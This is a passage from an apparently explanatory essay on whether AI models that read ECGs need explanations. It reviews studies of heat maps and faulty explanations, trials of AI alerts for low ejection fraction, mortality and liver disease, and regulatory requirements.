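*An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* shows why acceptance may not lead to closer scrutiny. Cardiologists in the study were willing to use an explainable tool for predicting the return of atrial fibrillation. One said that doctors have little time to look at ECGs and scores in detail, and that AI makes it easier to get the numbers.

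### Two doctors look at heat maps

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) asked whether heat maps could show doctors how a network tells men from women in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*. They took a network that had learned to distinguish real ECGs from synthetic ones and retrained it to identify sex, using 5,000 recordings from PTB-XL. It was correct for 74% of test ECGs. They then produced 919 heat maps of correctly classified ECGs with Grad-CAM, which they chose partly because Hicks and colleagues had obtained informative maps with it for the same task.

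Two practising physicians, one in Britain and one in Denmark, evaluated a sample of the maps. Their experience was in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology rather than cardiology. In recorded interviews, they commented on maps with the ECG drawn on top, asked questions and suggested improvements. Each then studied 15 maps of normal ECGs that the network had classified with the greatest certainty, without knowing the patients' sex. They wrote separate summaries before discussing the maps and agreeing on a verdict.

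Neither physician could name a waveform feature that consistently matched the highlighted areas. They had expected the maps to mark the same part of every QRS complex, such as the downslope of the R wave, but most didn't. They suspected that the network was reacting to noise in the poorer recordings. They also noticed that the maps for women were mostly dark blue, the colour for low importance. This was true of 93% of the women's maps and 60% of the men's. The physicians suggested that the network detected male patterns and classified an ECG as female when they were absent.

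The clinicians asked for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the data, which the maps didn't show. By the end, they had less confidence in the network. They agreed that the maps did not help them identify differences between men's and women's ECGs. Storås and colleagues concluded that such maps are not useful in the clinic.

Storås and colleagues blame the explanation method rather than the network for this negative impression. But the loss of confidence may have been partly justified, since the network was wrong on a quarter of the test ECGs and Grad-CAM has performed poorly in tests of faithfulness. The study can't show whether it was justified, because the physicians made no decisions that could be judged right or wrong.

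How the ECGs were presented may also have affected the result. Hicks and colleagues had used a single averaged beat, while this network received ten seconds of signal, so its maps were spread over many beats. Storås and colleagues think averaged beats might have been easier to interpret. The study had only two participants, so it shows that heat maps can reduce confidence, but not how often they do.

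### ECG readers and faulty explanations

Experiments that record ECG readers' diagnoses before and after an explanation are rare. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena to diagnose 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI. A cardiologist had prepared the written explanations, but the participants thought the AI had generated them. The AI's diagnosis was right for 14 of the 20 ECGs. Eight explanations were wrong or not fully relevant, so at least two correct diagnoses came with a faulty explanation.

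The researchers randomly assigned the readers to two groups. One group made a diagnosis, could revise it after seeing the AI's answer, and could revise it again after reading the explanation. The other group saw the AI's answer together with the ECG, made a diagnosis, and could revise it after reading the explanation.

The readers rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was. They rated correct explanations only slightly higher than faulty ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. All the faulty explanations accompanied ECGs of medium or high difficulty, where readers most need help and may be least able to spot a mistake.

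Readers who rated the explanations more highly also changed their diagnoses more often (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, although the second was not statistically significant. Ratings also correlated strongly with trust in AI at the end of the experiment (0.71). Trust rose significantly among the residents but not among the specialists.

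These correlations don't show that the explanations caused the changes. Residents gave the explanations higher ratings and probably also had more mistakes to correct. The count of changed diagnoses also seems to include those that readers changed after seeing the AI's answer alone. To prevent early distrust, the first five cases all had a correct diagnosis and explanation, which may have made readers more trusting than they would be in practice.

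Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, examined accuracy in this ECG experiment and in another with 12 radiologists who read knee scans. AI advice was useful, but adding explanations could have no effect or even reduce accuracy, which the researchers call the white-box paradox. Because 40% of the explanations in the ECG experiment were deliberately faulty, it shows the danger of poor explanations more clearly than the potential of good ones.

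### An experiment with ultrasound images

The most detailed comparison of predictions with and without explanations comes from medical imaging, not from ECGs. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images, much as prototype models do for ECGs.

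| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Time per image | Not comparable | 17.2 s | 19.6 s |

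The estimate alone reduced the error considerably. When the explanation was added, the only statistically significant change was a small rise in confidence.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A sonographer who first estimates 200 days, sees a model estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model, a weight of advice of 0.65. The average weight of advice was also 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate, and 0.71 when they saw explanations too, again not a significant change.

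Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate, and some of the others became less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not easily choose in advance which staff should see explanations.

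The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying it every time. In the final stage, they ignored the model's better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. The explanations had not made it clear enough when the model was more reliable than they were. Sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than judge its age by eye, so they might respond differently in a familiar task.

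The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The statistical tests treated the stages as if each had different participants, which usually makes a real change harder to detect. But everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Other medical experiments give mixed results. In one described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, marks on chest X-rays showed the area behind each prediction. Internal medicine and emergency doctors became significantly more accurate, while radiologists mainly became more confident. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant choice in which explanations of wrong predictions led to worse treatment decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations.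 Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones.

One proposed remedy for over-reliance on AI is to make people think before they accept its advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which people often followed even wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the case carefully. Asking doctors to record their own diagnosis first would be a simple way to do this. However, in the two experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, accuracy was higher when readers saw the AI's answer first. In the ECG experiment, the AI was considerably more accurate than the average reader, so readers who recorded their own diagnosis first may have kept mistakes that the AI could have corrected.

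### The case against explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that explanations of single predictions can falsely reassure doctors. A heat map on a chest X-ray may mark a region that contains lung tissue, the edge of the heart and an artefact, without showing which of them mattered. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the sign they would have used, and then treat the map as confirmation. The explanation may also be wrong for a particular patient, and the doctor has no way of knowing. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations (quoted in Nicolson and colleagues).

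The experiments support parts of this argument. The ECG readers in Siena barely distinguished correct explanations from faulty ones, and the participants in the ultrasound study became slightly more confident but not clearly more accurate. But the physicians in the Storås study became less confident. Doctors know no reliable sign of a patient's sex on an ECG, so these physicians had nothing familiar to read into the maps. If a map for an old infarction marked the Q wave, a cardiologist would recognise a textbook sign. Maps are therefore probably most likely to give false reassurance for familiar diagnoses, where they tend to mark what doctors already look at.

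The main reply is that explanations can still help developers and auditors, which Ghassemi and colleagues also accept. Shaulian and colleagues recommend using explanations to detect artefacts, compare a model with established ECG knowledge and investigate unexpected errors, but not to replace clinical validation. FactorECG's developers used SHAP in this way when they noticed that their LVEF model was partly detecting heart attacks.

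A heat map that is useful in an audit can mislead a doctor at the bedside, because the auditor has many cases and can run further tests. If 300 of 1,000 maps highlight the calibration pulse at the start of the recording, an auditor can remove the pulse from all the recordings and see whether the predictions change. A doctor who has to make a decision about one patient can't tell from that patient's map whether the pulse is highlighted because of a fault in the model or in the map.

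Using many cases doesn't solve every problem, because a method that favours tall waves will still favour them in the average of 1,000 maps. Nicolson and colleagues also cite work in which explanations were ineffective at revealing false associations that a model had learned. Auditors therefore need to treat a pattern in the maps as a hypothesis to test.

### A finding that a doctor can check

A doctor can check the explanation "the QRS complex is wide" by measuring the complex. If it lasts 90 ms, the explanation is false and the doctor has a reason to doubt the prediction. A heat map that highlights 40 ms of the trace shows only that those 40 ms mattered to the prediction. Nothing on the ECG could contradict the map, so it doesn't help the doctor recognize a wrong prediction. *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* argues that physicians will probably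 find a prediction hard to apply if they don't know which finding led to it.

Gliner, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification*, try to explain predictions in the physician's own "language" of ECG features. Their method places purple marks on photographs of paper ECGs, and the marks agreed closely with the interpretations of three electrophysiologists. In left bundle branch block, for example, the marks fell on the wide QRS complexes, but the people looking at them supplied the description "wide". Cardiologists can do this for a disease they know, but they couldn't have done it for the slurred downstroke in lead aVL before Obermeyer and colleagues described it.

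Counterfactual ECGs come closer to being checkable, because they show a doctor how the waveform would have to change for the prediction to change. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* notes that such a change can reverse the prediction or make clinical sense without doing both. The doctor can judge only whether it makes clinical sense, so the software has to report whether it reverses the prediction.

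Even a correct, named finding may not be enough. The tests of ECG-R1 suggested that a model's explanation can include a true finding that played no part in its diagnosis. For a condition such as low LVEF, a doctor who confirms that the QRS complex is wide still doesn't know how likely the condition is, because many people with a wide complex have a normal LVEF. The doctor also needs to know how much the finding changed the predicted risk and how often the model is right in similar patients. The physicians in the Storås study asked for part of this when they requested the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the data.

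## Can an ECG model be validated without being explained?

Doctors may not need to know how a model works if they know what happens to patients when they act on its predictions. As Sau and Ng explain, doctors already use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help, and doctors often can't fully explain their own decisions either. They add that requiring explanations could restrict models to reasoning that people can follow. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Rudin takes nearly the opposite position, that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models.

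The argument works only if someone runs the trials, and researchers have now run several for AI-read ECGs. They randomly choose which doctors or patients get the model's output and compare the results with usual care. The trials measure the combined effect of the alert and doctors' responses to it.

### Alerts for a weak heart muscle

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the first of these trials, known as EAGLE. The researchers randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams either to receive results from a network that detects a low LVEF or to provide usual care. The teams recorded routine ECGs from 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an LVEF of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of the others, a difference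 of about one diagnosis for every 200 patients.

The doctors received a report of whether the result was positive or negative. If it was positive, an email suggested that they consider an ultrasound scan. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, the report also contained a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Doctors who took no action got weekly reminders (*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*). Yao, McCoy and colleagues (2019) describe how they developed the report with several groups of physicians in *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*. None of these accounts mentions a heat map or any other explanation of an individual result.

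Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a different network on 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. In one group, doctors saw an on-screen alert when a patient was at high risk. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed a low LVEF in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% of the others.

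The table covers only the patients the networks flagged. In the usual-care groups, the networks analysed the ECGs but the doctors didn't see the results. The last row for EAGLE assumes that every diagnosis came from a scan.

| Flagged patients | EAGLE, alerts | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, alerts | Taiwan, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an ultrasound scan | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
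| Newly diagnosed with a low LVEF | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Diagnoses per 100 scans | About 39 | About 38 | 34 | 20 |

In EAGLE, the alerts led doctors to scan more of the flagged patients, and each scan was about as likely to find a weak heart as in usual care. Half of the flagged patients still had no scan. In Taiwan, doctors scanned slightly fewer of the flagged patients with alerts than without them, but found more disease per scan. This is puzzling, because an alert that is the same for every flagged patient can't help a doctor choose which of them to scan. Tsai and colleagues report that more of the flagged patients saw a cardiologist in the alert group (29.3% versus 23.5%), but they added this analysis after looking at the data. Chance may also have contributed to the higher yield per scan.

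*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these two trials with one in pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Doctors made 36% more new diagnoses with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 12 to 64%). But every woman in the Nigerian intervention group had an ultrasound scan as part of the study, so the researchers would probably have found extra cases there even if the network had been useless. The paper rates the certainty of the main result as high in its text but low in its table. The lower rating seems fairer, because the doctors knew which group they were in and the trials differed in method and length.

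All three trials counted diagnoses as their main outcome. Aspirin was accepted because it relieved pain, and the equivalent evidence for an ECG model would be that patients live longer or feel better. In the Taiwanese hospital trial, 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with alerts and 4.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty days is also too short for heart failure drugs to have much effect.

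### Alerts for the risk of death

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured deaths in a trial of 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan. The network estimated each patient's risk of dying, and in the intervention group the doctor got a warning message if the risk was above a preset threshold. The researchers asked doctors to take the alerts seriously but let them decide on care (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*).

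Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), which only just reached statistical significance. The benefit was mostly in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower with alerts. Those patients also received more intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

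The benefit looks too large in one secondary result. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart disease in the alert group and 2.4% in the other group, a reduction of more than 90%. If about a tenth of the patients were high-risk, as the researchers' description of the threshold suggests, that is roughly 2 deaths versus 19. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 44% to 99%.

Lin and colleagues write that they don't yet fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. The network's risk score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and a standard early warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs. In the control group, patients with high-risk ECGs were also more likely to die of cancer and sepsis. The network therefore seems to partly measure how ill a patient is in general.

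The cardiologist Rohan Khera, who was not involved, told Merschel that the benefit may have come from doctors spending more time with some patients and testing them more, rather than from the predictions. A trial could test this by adding a third group, in which doctors would get the same number of alerts, but based on the early warning score instead of the network. If just as many patients survived in that group, the hospital wouldn't need the network.

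A hospital that uses the same alert for similar patients could reasonably expect a similar benefit without settling this question. The question matters when the hospital wants to change something, such as sending the alerts to nurses or using the score to choose who gets a particular drug.

### Liver disease and a smart stethoscope

A trial called DULCE, published in December 2025, is an even clearer example of a useful prediction without a familiar sign. Its network screens for advanced liver disease, which cardiologists don't diagnose from an ECG. The researchers randomly assigned primary care teams at 45 American practices to AI screening or usual care (Boateng and Duong (2026), in *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis*). The trial included 15,596 adults, and doctors diagnosed advanced disease in about twice as many patients in the AI group (Verma (2026), in *AI-Enhanced ECGs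 Doubles Detection of Advanced chronic Liver Disease*). They found liver scarring of any degree in 1.7% of patients with AI and 0.5% without. Among patients the network flagged, they found it in 8.4% with AI and 1.1% without (EMJ, *AI ECG Screening Improves Liver Cirrhosis Detection*).

These percentages show how many cases doctors found, not how many existed. Few doctors test for liver scarring without a reason, so almost any prompt to test more people would raise the numbers. Sending the same number of prompts for patients chosen by age, weight and diabetes would show how much the ECG adds.

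*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial that gave 96 general practices a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG, and compared them with 109 other practices. The doctors saw a yes or no for each of low LVEF, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After a year, the practices with the stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

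The main reason is probably that the doctors rarely used the device. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so they examined fewer than 2% of them. Use also fell over time, which clinicians blamed on the way the device fitted into their work. When the researchers took account of who had been examined, heart failure diagnoses were 2.33 times as common in the intervention group. But doctors choose whom to examine, and they may well choose patients who already seem ill. This second comparison is no longer randomised evidence and depends on how well the researchers matched the patients (StatsChat, a statistics blog, 2026).

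TRICORDER gives health services information they can't get from accuracy figures alone. No practice received explanations, however, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped. A trial could test this directly by giving half the doctors an alert without an explanation and the other half the same alert with one.

### What a trial leaves unknown

A trial measures one version of a model, on the patients and equipment of its time. This weakens the comparison with drugs. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, although patients may respond differently, but a network's input changes with the recorder, its filters and how staff place the electrodes. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review of the field, reports that researchers have run most prospective studies where they developed the models.

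The review describes a network that predicts death within five years, whose threshold transferred badly to a new dataset. The network gave false warnings to 24.2% of survivors at the hospital where researchers developed it, but to 67.2% in UK Biobank with the same threshold. A higher threshold would reduce the false warnings, but it would not improve how the network ranks patients, which was also worse in UK Biobank (an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.83).

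Someone who knew which features the network used might have predicted this. Suppose a network detects a weak heart partly from a small notch in the QRS complex, and a hospital buys recorders whose filters smooth the notch away. Engineers who knew about the notch could check whether the new recorders preserve it before installing them. Otherwise, they might discover the problem only after the network had missed patients, and a weak heart muscle can go unnoticed for a long time. Knowing the feature would also help them repair the network, for example by retraining it on ECGs recorded with different filters.

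More testing can replace some of this knowledge. A hospital can run a model on its own patients before anyone acts on the results, and repeat the test whenever it changes its recorders or the company updates the model. Testing can also find groups for whom a model works poorly. The same review describes a heart failure network that was less accurate in young Black patients, especially women. Researchers can find such a gap by comparing error rates, without knowing its cause. However, they have to think to check the group, and a rare group may include too few patients for a reliable comparison. These tests would also miss any shortcut that works at every site.

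The case for explanation also assumes that the explanation is right. An unfaithful heat map could lead engineers to protect the wrong part of the trace. Sau and Ng conclude that some explainability is necessary but that completely understanding the model is an unrealistic goal. Even partial knowledge could help set limits on a model's use if someone has tested it. For example, if engineers had shown that a model's accuracy drops sharply when a filter removes everything above 40 Hz, they could exclude recorders with that filter, even without knowing which feature the network used.

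Doctors also have trouble checking a model's warning at the bedside when the ECG shows no visible sign. In a Taiwanese trial called ARISE, an AI system alerted cardiologists to ECGs that suggested a blocked coronary artery, and the median time from arrival to opening the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. A cardiologist who gets such an alert can check it within seconds by looking for a raised ST segment. But the review notes that the pattern for a low LVEF is often too subtle for doctors to check, even with a heat map, so they need an ultrasound scan to verify the warning.

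### What regulators ask for

Regulators do not require a full explanation of a model before it can be sold. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of each clearance, which normally covers the intended use and the evidence of performance. The company doesn't have to identify which ECG features its network uses.

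In non-binding principles issued in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators asked companies to tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when available. US law exempts some decision software from device regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a signal such as an ECG, so adding an explanation to an ECG model would not free a company from regulation.

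Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an independent body, and its manufacturer must supply clinical evidence. The EU's AI Act classifies AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk. Their manufacturers must give users enough information to interpret the output and use it appropriately, including the device's accuracy and known risks. This probably doesn't require them to identify every feature the model has learned. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest.

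Unexplained models are already on the market under these rules. Hodson (2026) reports on an FDA-cleared network that detects an LVEF of 40% or less from a routine ECG. A company that distributes it says that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals about $136 per assessment in 2026. Payment shows that the product is in use, but not that it benefits patients.

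### Screening before a confirmatory test

The need for an explanation depends on what happens after a positive result. An unexplained model is easiest to justify in cases like screening for a low LVEF, where the next step is an ultrasound scan and nobody starts treatment because of the ECG alone. If the network was wrong, the patient has lost some time and may have worried.

The health service still needs to know how many scans it will take to find one patient with a low LVEF, which depends heavily on who has the ECG. In the Taiwanese hospital trial, about one in three scans of flagged patients found a low LVEF. The review cites a study of outpatients in which only 4.9 to 6.9% of positive results were correct, although the study used a stricter definition of a low LVEF. At that rate, doctors would scan 14 to 20 patients to find one. A hospital can measure this with its own records before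 it switches on the alerts, without explaining the model.

A confirmatory test protects only the patients whom the network flags. In EAGLE, about 6% of patients had a positive result, and 19.5% of those patients in the alert group were diagnosed with a low LVEF. They made up about 1.2% of the alert group, but 2.1% of the group was diagnosed in total, so more than 40% of the new diagnoses were in patients with a negative ECG result. Many of these patients may have had only a mildly reduced LVEF, because researchers had designed the network to detect values of 35% or less. A doctor who cancelled scans because of negative results would still have missed them. Using the network to rule out disease would need its own trial.

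A normal scan doesn't always mean that a positive ECG was a false alarm. In the study that introduced the low-LVEF network, people with a positive ECG and a normal scan were about five times as likely to develop a weak heart over the next five years. Doctors then have to decide whether to repeat the scan, and how often. It would help them to know whether the network had detected an early sign of muscle damage, which would justify follow-up, or only a quirk of the recorder.

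### Treatment based on the prediction itself

Some predictions can't be confirmed with a test. Sau and Ng discuss giving anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding, to people whose ECG suggests that they will develop atrial fibrillation. A monitor worn for several weeks might detect atrial fibrillation that already occurs occasionally, but it can't confirm that the condition will begin in three years. If doctors prescribed anticoagulants based on the prediction, some patients who would never have developed atrial fibrillation would bleed. Sau and Ng therefore want trials showing that the practice is beneficial, and they want doctors and patients to make the decision together.

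The sudden-death network of Obermeyer and colleagues raises the same problem with higher stakes, because the treatment is an implanted defibrillator. At the rate of 7% a year found in Sweden, about 93 of every 100 high-risk patients who received one would not have died suddenly that year even without it. If the devices prevented half of the deaths, they would save three or four people a year, but all 100 would face the risks of surgery, infection and unnecessary shocks because no scan can identify the seven in advance.

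Accurate predictions, even if confirmed at many hospitals, can't justify implanting defibrillators in the patients the network flags. The network might correctly predict who will die, but a defibrillator might still not save them, for example if their hearts stop without a rhythm that a shock can correct. A trial would settle the question if it randomly assigned flagged patients, particularly those with a normal LVEF, to a defibrillator or usual care, and counted complications and deaths from any cause. The trial would have to exclude patients who qualify for a defibrillator under current guidelines, since withholding one from them would be unethical.

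Such a trial could go ahead before anyone has explained the network. But it would take years, and hospitals would probably replace some of their recorders in that time. The researchers would need to fix the network version and the threshold at the start, and store the raw ECGs to test later versions on the same patients. It would take little extra work to measure known signs at enrolment, such as the slurred downstroke in lead aVL. If patients with the slur benefited from a defibrillator and other flagged patients didn't, doctors would have a sign they could check and a reason to limit the treatment to those who have it.
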